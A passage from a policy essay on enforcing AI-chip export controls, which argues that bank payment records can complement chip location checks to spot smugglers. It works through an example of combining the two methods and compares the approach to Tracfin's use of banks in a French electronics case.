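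Payment records can also help monitor sales of chips that have no usable location feature, or whose owners have not agreed to switch it on. Janford allegedly exported 400 A100s, a model that dates from 2020. If a government introduces new security features today, most chips will not have them for years, but sales of older chips still create payment records.

Buyers of large orders often pay a deposit, so the payment may give a warning before the chips ship. Customs officers cannot act until there is a shipment, and location checks cannot work until a chip is installed. Only the seller's own checks come as early, and a salesperson with a large commission at stake may not be thorough. The buyer's bank earns little from any one transfer, so it has less reason to overlook a problem, though it would be reluctant to lose a big customer.

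Combining methods could do more than improving any one of them. Suppose location checks find 1,000 buyers whose chips have stopped replying. Of these, 100 are smugglers, and the rest have switched the chips off, sent them for repair or lost their internet connection. Investigators ask the banks for these buyers' records and look for unexplained money from abroad, or for payments from the companies that supposedly bought the chips second-hand. If this check catches 70 per cent of the smugglers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, 115 suspects remain, 70 of them smugglers.

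Because somebody else has given the banks the names, they can do this without a product code or any knowledge of AI chips. This approach resembles the way Tracfin used banks in the French electronics case. It would require much less new law than the full design, since investigators can already obtain a suspect's domestic records, but investigators would still need faster ways to get records from abroad, where many of the buyers' accounts are likely to be.
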